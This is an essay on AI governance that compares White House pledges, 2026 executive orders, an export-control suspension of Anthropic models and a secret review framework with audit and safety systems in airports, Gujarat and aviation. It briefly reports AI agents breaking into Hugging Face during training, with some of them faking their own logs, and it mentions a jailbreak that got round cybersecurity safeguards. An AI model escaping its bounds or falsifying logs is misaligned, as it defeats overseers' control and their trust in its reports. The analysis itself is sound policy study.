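In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to make eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, guard the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms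 to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House's voluntary AI commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so they did not apply to a company's next model if it merely matched its rivals' best. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best.

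In 2025 Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. Random answers would agree half the time, so many of the questions must have been hard to answer. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement, which the whole team then settled by discussion.

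On average, the companies met 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI met 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Apple four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%, and 11 of the 16 had published nothing that counted towards their score. This was one of the promises that mattered most, because anyone who steals the weights can ignore the developer's safeguards.

Some scores are too generous. Half the companies make no models that produce audio or images, yet they got full marks for labelling such content, which is worth 4 of the 30 points. Other scores are probably too harsh, because the companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, and a firm has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Outsiders could not tell a company that quietly kept all its promises from one that did nothing, just as they cannot tell apart New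 York employers that publish no audit.

It is also impossible to tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group already worked much as the commitments described. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they also do to advertise the models. A more promising sign of change is that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models directly.

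On the four-question test, the commitments do best on how the harm would occur, since they name biological weapons, hacking and the theft of weights. They do badly on the other three questions because the evidence that they changed behaviour is weak, outsiders could check little, and the White House set up neither monitoring nor penalties. Wang and colleagues recommend an easy improvement, that each company publish a report on what it did about each commitment six months after signing.

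### The order dropped in May 2026

Donald Trump began his second term by freeing AI companies from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes his change of course to a new class of models that find software flaws very quickly. The first was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company withheld from the public because it considered the model too dangerous.

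On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on planes, the White House canceled it. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning without other officials knowing. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

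The draft order would have told federal agencies to strengthen their own computer systems. It would also have invited developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 90 days before release, so that officials and chosen partners could find and repair software flaws first. It would not have bound any company, and one clause ruled out any compulsory licence.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but conceded that it had drawbacks. Ninety days is a long delay in a fast-moving competition, and the government's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), might not have kept up, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Officials could also have favoured some firms when choosing partners. But Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that without the order the government would still get access to models, through private arrangements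 with no stable rules, and would have to improvise when an attack came.

Trump called off the ceremony because people close to the industry objected to what the order might lead to. They evidently did not think that voluntary review was just for show. If Trump had wanted only to look active, he would have gone ahead, since the guests were on their way, the order placed little burden on the companies, and most Americans tell pollsters that they want safety rules. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's own movement had asked for mandatory testing. Olson's theory of small groups therefore explains the episode better than Mayhew's theory of credit claiming.

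### The 2 June order

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, this time in private. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes: the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's view that the shorter period was a victory for the industry. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger fight, because practically the same document became policy.

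According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

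Suppose a new model can find 900 serious flaws in the software that hospitals use, and the suppliers can repair 15 a day. They would need 60 days to repair them all, so cutting the window from 90 days to 30 would leave half the flaws open, unless the trusted partners then had the model to themselves for another month. If the suppliers could repair 30 a day, the cut would do no harm. The right length depends on how fast people can repair software, not on how much the industry dislikes delay.

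For hacking, the review addresses the way harm would occur, because defenders get the tool before attackers do. But a model that was very good at designing pathogens and poor at hacking would not qualify for review. The threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot check it, and companies that decline to take part face no penalty. The review's effect on behaviour is also uncertain, because leading developers had agreed with the Commerce Department earlier in the year to let CAISI test models before release.

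The part of the order about the government's own systems looks more protective. Within 30 days, the Department of Homeland Security had to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' computers, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with industry to find flaws and distribute repairs. Repairing a flaw stops every attacker from using it, including one who uses a foreign model that no American official has reviewed. Schneier favored intelligence work over airport guards for a similar reason, and the public sees as little of software repair as it does of intelligence work.

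Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but complained that the administration was redoing something it had hastily dismantled in its first year. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy dealt with cybersecurity and national security and did not address wider worries about AI safety.

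### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out compulsory licences, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The directive took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably tell which users it covered, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, The Free Press Journal reports. Access began to return on 1 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of US export controls of its kind.

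According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. It bypassed Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks such as identifying flaws in software. Anthropic (2026) replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and that other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including several of its own older models, two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the withdrawal took away little that attackers could not have found elsewhere. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for the government to rebut, and officials published no rebuttal.

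Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a filter that detects and blocks the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and researchers from CAISI tested it. The company also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

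A filter that works 99% of the time may not stop someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic says that whatever gets past the filter isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is one of the models Anthropic says could produce the same demonstration. If the demonstration itself was the danger, the fix moved it from one Anthropic product to another. The fix makes more sense if officials feared that the same trick would unlock Fable 5's stronger hacking abilities, which older models lack. The public cannot tell which concern officials had.

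The government never published the directive, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests the most likely basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters about chips bound for China, but it had never used the power this broadly. Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the directive, because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. However, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

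In August five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it used to judge a model a security risk, which agencies decided, and what a company could do to contest the decision. They warned in their letter that sudden shutdowns would push customers towards Chinese models (Gioino 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price mattered more, though he agreed that unpredictability made things worse.

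The June withdrawal changed behaviour at once, anybody could see that the models had gone, and the directive had legal force. It did better on these three questions than any pledge. On the fourth question, whether it blocked the route to harm, the public evidence suggests that it did little, though officials may know something they have not disclosed. It also differs from the usual performative measure, since officials explained almost nothing and held no ceremony.

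The suspension's larger effect may be on later decisions. A company that has seen a rival lose its best product for 19 days has a strong reason to cooperate with a nominally voluntary review. But companies respond better to a threat when they know what triggers it. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The dispute was therefore mostly about the process, and the Commerce Department could have settled much of it by publishing a page of reasons.

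### A review framework that the public cannot read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. They finished on time, and on 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it at the White House. The administration decided not to publish it. In early November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

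Outsiders know about the framework only through leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or the risk. Companies hand over models that are nearly ready for launch, and several agencies share the review.

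The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would exempt the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review was unlikely to cover them anyway. Smaller American developers disagree about how this affects them. They avoid the delay, but customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

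One reported provision goes further than SB 53. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and the company's staff would have only limited access. This would cover part of the period when a developer uses a powerful model internally before anyone outside knows about it. But models still in training, like those that OpenAI's agents ran on when they broke into Hugging Face, might never reach the review. Nobody outside can confirm that the provision exists in this form.

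Some secrecy is defensible. If the NSA published its test, developers could tune a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities the government fears most. Those reasons don't apply to who runs the review, how long it takes, how companies become trusted partners, or what happens to a model that fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, complained of a licensing regime made behind closed doors.

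Gioino reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had read a draft of the framework and sent in changes in late July. Stigler would expect such an arrangement to suit the companies involved. Secrecy also removes the remedy in Peltzman's version of the theory, because people can't protest that a rule favours the industry if they can't read it. The framework may be protecting the public well, but it is harder for outsiders to verify than Local Law 144, whose text is at least public.

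### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, five weeks before the midterms, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The signing followed breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that summer. The same day, he signed an order directing federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

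The terms fit on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from breaking into computer systems.
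2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord covers more of the ways AI could cause severe harm than the June order does, and it applies during training, when the Hugging Face hack happened. It is also more precise than the 2023 commitments, because it sets out specific bodies for each company to create, with specific jobs. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

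Suppose an outside auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to reach the internet. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which should have it fixed. If the repair would delay a launch by two months and the directors decide to postpone the repair, the Accord does not require anyone to tell the government or the public, and the company faces no penalty.

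On the day of the signing, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made government review of AI models mandatory. They could point to the Accord as an alternative, but it may not have decided the outcome, since the administration had disclaimed mandatory licensing in June.

Supporters gave several reasons for preferring a pledge. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared the document to a constitution and presented it as proof that a divided industry could govern itself. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that safety does not conflict with innovation because it is how a company earns trust. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of public confidence that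 the technology works as intended. Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Huang's argument holds for harms that customers notice. An airline will stop paying for an AI agent that deletes its bookings. It has much less reason to care how well the developer guards its model weights, which is the kind of protection where outside pressure matters most. Zuckerberg's reason is closer to Schneier's defence of reassurance, which is weak when nobody can measure the risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing the most advanced development, signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start". The text is compatible with that view, since it says laws may eventually make sense, but it gives no date.

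The better argument for the Accord is speed. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies, and the White House announced the first deadlines (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will set minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors three months after signing the Accord. Illinois allowed six months between signing its audit law and the first audits.

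Oddly, each company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for settling the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. The companies write those standards themselves, as they do under SB 53. There is no deadline for finishing the audits and no rule on whether anyone outside will see the findings. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

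The Accord's promise of an auditor also adds little for signatories covered by the Illinois law, which would have required one within weeks. The Accord could still add something if its auditors check whether the controls work, which the Illinois audits do not.

So far the Accord has mostly been a display of concern. To show that it does more, its supporters could name the auditors, publish what each one may examine, and release a summary of the findings, all of which would take fairly little effort. Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them, and be open to public checking. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments and fits the companies better, but it gives outsiders no more to check.

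### International declarations

Governments have also made a series of non-binding promises to each other, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi traces in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*. In November 2023, 28 governments signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Governments issued further statements in Seoul six months later and in Paris nine months after that, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted another in New Delhi in early 2026.

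Floridi compares repeated government declarations on AI to inflation. When a central bank prints more money without more goods to buy, each note is worth less. Similarly, when governments issue more urgent declarations without more power to enforce them, each declaration counts for less. The first may set an agenda and the second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth, people have learned that no action follows. Floridi calls this the "crying wolf" effect, though he stresses that the danger is real.

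Floridi objects to only some non-binding promises. Some are "iterative" and lead towards binding law, as decades of voluntary guidelines on data protection led to the European Union's privacy law. Others are "substitutive" and take the place of law. Floridi gives four signs that a promise is iterative: a review date or expiry clause, a timetable for a binding text, duties for named parties, and some monitoring or reporting. He finds the summit declarations mostly substitutive. By the same signs, the White House Accord is a mixed case. It gives duties to six named companies and provides for audits, but the results go only to the companies' own boards, and there is no timetable for a law.

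He says that repeated declarations lose their credibility, and also that they give vulnerable people a false sense of protection. These claims are in tension, because declarations cannot reassure people who no longer believe them. They could both be true if companies learn to ignore the declarations while the public still trusts them. But after three years of summits, most Americans still think that AI is developing too fast, which suggests that the declarations have not reassured the public.

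In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A working alert system would be useful, since California's law did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face hack. Floridi accepts that evidence that declarations make binding agreements more likely would refute his argument. A deadline for turning the Paris Call's promises into rules would suggest that it might have this effect, but it sets none.

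## Evidence from airport screening, pollution audits and air safety

Nobody has measured whether any pledge, order or law on AI has lowered the risk of severe harm. Other industries have longer records, and in a few of them people have checked the results directly, by trying to smuggle fake bombs through airport checkpoints, resampling factory waste or examining wrecked aircraft.

### Undercover tests at US airports

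Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) after the September 2001 attacks, and few government safety measures are as visible as its passenger checkpoints. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) revealed that testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off a metal detector, and the officer who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Even allowing for the small sample, the screeners were probably catching fewer than one item in eight.

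In 2013 the head of the TSA excused earlier failures by calling the testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly how screeners worked. John Roth, the inspector general of the department that runs the TSA, ruled out that excuse for the new tests. His *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (2015) reports that ordinary auditors with no special training carried out the tests at eight airports, with consistent results across them. The equipment, the procedures and the staff had all failed. The detailed results are classified, so the figure of 67 out of 70 comes from officials who spoke to reporters.

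Roth's office tested 20 airports in 2017, and screeners or their equipment failed more than half the time. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". Fox 32 Chicago's *TSA agents routinely fail to spot threats, federal investigation finds* reports that CBS put the rate above 70%. If these leaks are right, detection rose from about 4% to between 20% and 30% in two years, although the second set of tests may have been easier.

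The TSA improved slowly, even though outsiders kept measuring its failures. The inspector general's office ran eight rounds of covert tests between 2004 and mid-2016, according to *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016). Its 2014 tests found no improvement in the screening of checked bags, on which the TSA had spent more than $550 million since 2009. By June 2019 the TSA had finished work on one of the eight recommendations from the 2017 tests, according to the office's testimony to Congress, *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019). In 2015 the TSA had set up a process to fix the weaknesses that tests exposed. Four years later, *Aviation Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the process had not yet resolved any of them.

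Publicity seems to have had more effect than the classified findings. The department moved the TSA's acting head to another job on the day the 2015 figure came out. That September, Roth told senators that the agency was making significant progress on his 17 recommendations on expedited screening, most of which it had previously rejected. A new administrator had arrived that summer, so the leak may not fully explain the progress.

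The TSA's hidden checks were also weak, although Schneier's contrast between showy guards and quiet detective work might suggest they were better than its visible ones. The agency oversees the vetting of airport workers, some of whom can reach aircraft and baggage that are off limits to passengers. Roth said that at larger airports its inspectors might look at as few as 1% of workers' applications, and that they usually saw photocopies of identity documents. He added that keeping intruders out of restricted areas had a lower priority than the checkpoint. Eleven years later, auditors found the TSA failing to enforce its vetting rules at about 20 airports. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them. Mani and Mukand's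 model predicts this kind of neglect, since travellers judge the agency by what they experience at the checkpoint.

### Does poor screening still deter attackers?

The TSA's best defence is that a checkpoint can prevent attacks without catching anybody. Its new administrator, Neffenger, said in 2015 that its mission was to "deter, detect, and disrupt" threats, and covert tests measure only detection.

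Suppose a plot needs four people to carry bombs through separate checkpoints. If screeners catch 4% of bombs, the chance that they stop at least one of the four is about 15%. If they catch 20%, it rises to 59%, and one arrest may expose the others. An organiser who cares about secrecy could reasonably give up at those odds. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but bombers with the same well-hidden device would probably all get through or all fail.

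Roth, the TSA's harshest official critic, also thought that nothing could easily replace the checkpoint. He pointed out that intelligence agencies had not known of 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001, which is a serious objection to Schneier's preference for intelligence work. But another of Roth's examples weakens that objection. French police questioned the "shoe bomber" Richard Reid and let him board, and the checkpoint also missed the explosives in his shoes.

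In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*, the agency also argued that the 2015 tests had covered only a "discrete segment" of its work and that the system as a whole remained effective. Roth considered it misleading to play down the tests this way. Still, checkpoint tests don't measure the effect of reinforced cockpit doors. Schneier credits these doors, along with passengers who fight back, for most of the real improvement since 2001. A locked door stops a hijacker who got a knife past the screeners, but it doesn't protect against a bomb.

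Nobody can measure how many attacks the checkpoints deterred, and for the reasons given in the first section, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that they work. Deterrence also depends on attackers overestimating the screeners, which is a good reason to classify the test results. But secrecy also spares the agency embarrassment, one of the few things that made it act.

Deterrence is a weaker argument for AI safeguards than for airport screening. Someone caught with a bomb at an airport goes to prison, so even a small chance of detection is frightening, but someone whose request a chatbot refuses can usually rephrase it and try again.

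### The Gujarat audit experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court order requires heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could check the same factory for at most three years in a row and the state regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. But factories chose and paid their own auditors, an arrangement that New York's hiring-algorithm law also uses. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average for an audit that would cost up to 40,000 rupees to do properly. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the samples they reported.

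Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not pick another.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, not from the factory.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
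4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories stayed under the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers secretly repeated measurements at some of these too, so they could compare the auditors' reports with the truth under each system.

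The ordinary audits were mostly false. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but repeat measurements found that 59% of all the factories exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, while the repeat measurements put only 19% there. A reading in that band makes a factory appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

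Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings in ordinary factories were within the limits, but auditors reported that 85% were, an exaggeration of 29 points. Under the new system the exaggeration was about five points, a fall of roughly 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where they had no reason to please the factory, so differences in character between auditors cannot explain the fall.

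Factories in the reformed group then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average reading was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

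The regulator treated the worst polluters more severely, which explains why only they improved. When a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of the regulator's actions were severe, such as threatening closure or cutting off its electricity. For factories above ten times the limit, more than 70% were severe. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them. When an AI audit goes only to a company's own board, as under the White House Accord, there is no regulator to act on it.

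The experiment tested the four reforms as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but that comparison was not randomised. About 30% of factories filed no audit, whether or not they were under the new system. Duflo and colleagues also warn that over a longer period the people repeating the measurements might collude with the auditors. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

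A court had created the audits, and the researchers raised the money for the common pool, so no minister had to justify public spending on better smoke samples to voters. After the results came in, the regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. Good evidence can therefore persuade officials to choose a dull measure, at least when someone else has paid for the evidence.

### Learning from crashes and near misses

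Aviation safety relies more on making it safe for people to tell the truth than on catching those who lie. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, has been independent of the transport department since 1975. It cannot write rules, issue fines or ground aircraft. Because it has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend, it can blame the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as readily as an airline or a pilot. Courts may not use its conclusions about the cause of a crash in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fight its findings. The transport secretary may reject its recommendations but must reply in writing within 90 days.

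Airline accidents are now too rare for the industry to learn enough from them alone, so it also collects reports of near misses. This practice grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's.

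The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the programme the next year. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. Some careless pilots escape punishment, but the industry learns about errors that no inspector would have seen. NASA has received more than two million reports.

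The Gujarat reform paid auditors for accuracy, while the aviation programme forgives pilots who admit mistakes. Both made telling the truth the better choice for the person who had the information. Airlines also had a reason to support the aviation programme, because a crash at one airline frightens passengers of the others.

No accident on a US passenger airliner killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Better engines, simulators and cockpit warnings account for much of that record, so it is unclear how much incident reporting contributed. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The safety board then found more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near that airport. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally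 and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the data and had not acted on them. Reports of near misses protect people only if someone is responsible for reading them and has the authority to change flight routes.

### The 737 MAX

The United States had the same safety board and reporting programme in place when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

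The FAA lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. Boeing calls them authorised representatives. They know the aircraft better than any FAA official, and there are far more of them. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Delegation had coincided with decades of improving safety. Dickinson's doubts about whether an AI regulator could ever match the companies' expertise would apply equally to the FAA.

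The MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In both crashes that sensor failed, and the software kept forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that four of Boeing's representatives knew of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software switched on unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The staff found no evidence that any of the four representatives had told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe the software as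 an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.

A 2016 Boeing survey helps explain why test results may go unreported. Of the representatives who answered, 39% had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Like Gujarat's auditors, they had a conflict of interest because the company they checked also paid them.

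FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of those who answered did not believe it would address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report them. In March 2016 the FAA allowed Boeing to remove mentions of the software from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing's managers had approved a more powerful version hours earlier.

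The committee's account, written by Democratic staff, describes the FAA's behaviour as regulatory capture. Boeing replied that it had learned "many hard lessons" and had cooperated fully, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Boeing and the FAA also suggested that the certification had complied with the agency's rules. If so, the rules were worse than they would seem if Boeing had simply cheated. The representatives also broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent.

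An incomplete maintenance log also contributed to the first crash. The software had misfired on the same aircraft during a flight the day before. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out which switches would disable it, and the plane landed safely. The captain logged some of the warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

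Even after the first crash, the FAA acted too slowly. That December, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed in March.

Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX for well over a year. In late 2020 Congress gave the FAA the job of approving individual representatives and made it illegal for companies to interfere with their work. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. This strong response was possible because investigators had the wreckage, the flight recorders and a clear count of the dead. An AI failure may leave much less to examine. During the Hugging Face hack, some of OpenAI's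 agents faked parts of their own logs.

### Splitting up the offshore oil regulator

From 1982 a single agency in the US Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. It brought in billions of dollars a year. Officials could see the benefits of a new lease in the budget, but a well-run inspection produced neither income nor news. A presidential commission later concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened the agency's safety oversight.

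On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Within a month the interior secretary announced that he would break up the agency that leased the seabed, collected royalties and enforced safety. A separate office took over royalties that October, and a year later the department split leasing and safety enforcement between two bureaus.

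The people who inspect rigs therefore no longer work for an organisation that collects money from drilling. The government also hired more inspectors and required companies to run formal safety management programmes, with outside audits. Fines were a weak point because, before the spill, the maximum was $35,000 a day for each violation, while operating a deepwater rig could cost $1 million a day. An operator could lose less by paying the fine than by stopping to make a repair, and renaming the agency does not change that.

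In 2016 GAO found that the safety bureau was still using investigation and enforcement policies that predated the spill. The split had removed a bad incentive but had not given the agency the skills it lacked. The spill record can't show whether the split has made drilling safer, because US waters have had no comparable spill since 2010 but also had none for about 40 years before that.

Ministers are tempted to reorganise an agency after a disaster because the change is visible and they can announce it in a week. Here the reorganisation also addressed a real conflict of interest. In AI, CAISI is in a similar position because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. This does not prove that CAISI's tests are lenient, but the testers' superiors have a goal besides safety.

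### What AI lacks

The reformed audits in Gujarat and the aviation system share three conditions, which the disappointing cases lacked in part.

| | Frequent events to measure | Checkers without a stake | Consequences for false or missing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Thousands of pollution readings | Auditors assigned at random and paid from a pool | Lower pay for inaccuracy |
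| Air accidents and near misses | Many near misses, few crashes | An independent board and NASA | Pilots who stay silent lose their protection from penalties |
| Airport screening | Repeated covert tests | An inspector general | Little penalty for slow repairs |
| 737 MAX certification | Simulator tests that the FAA never saw | Boeing paid the representatives | Serious only after the crashes |

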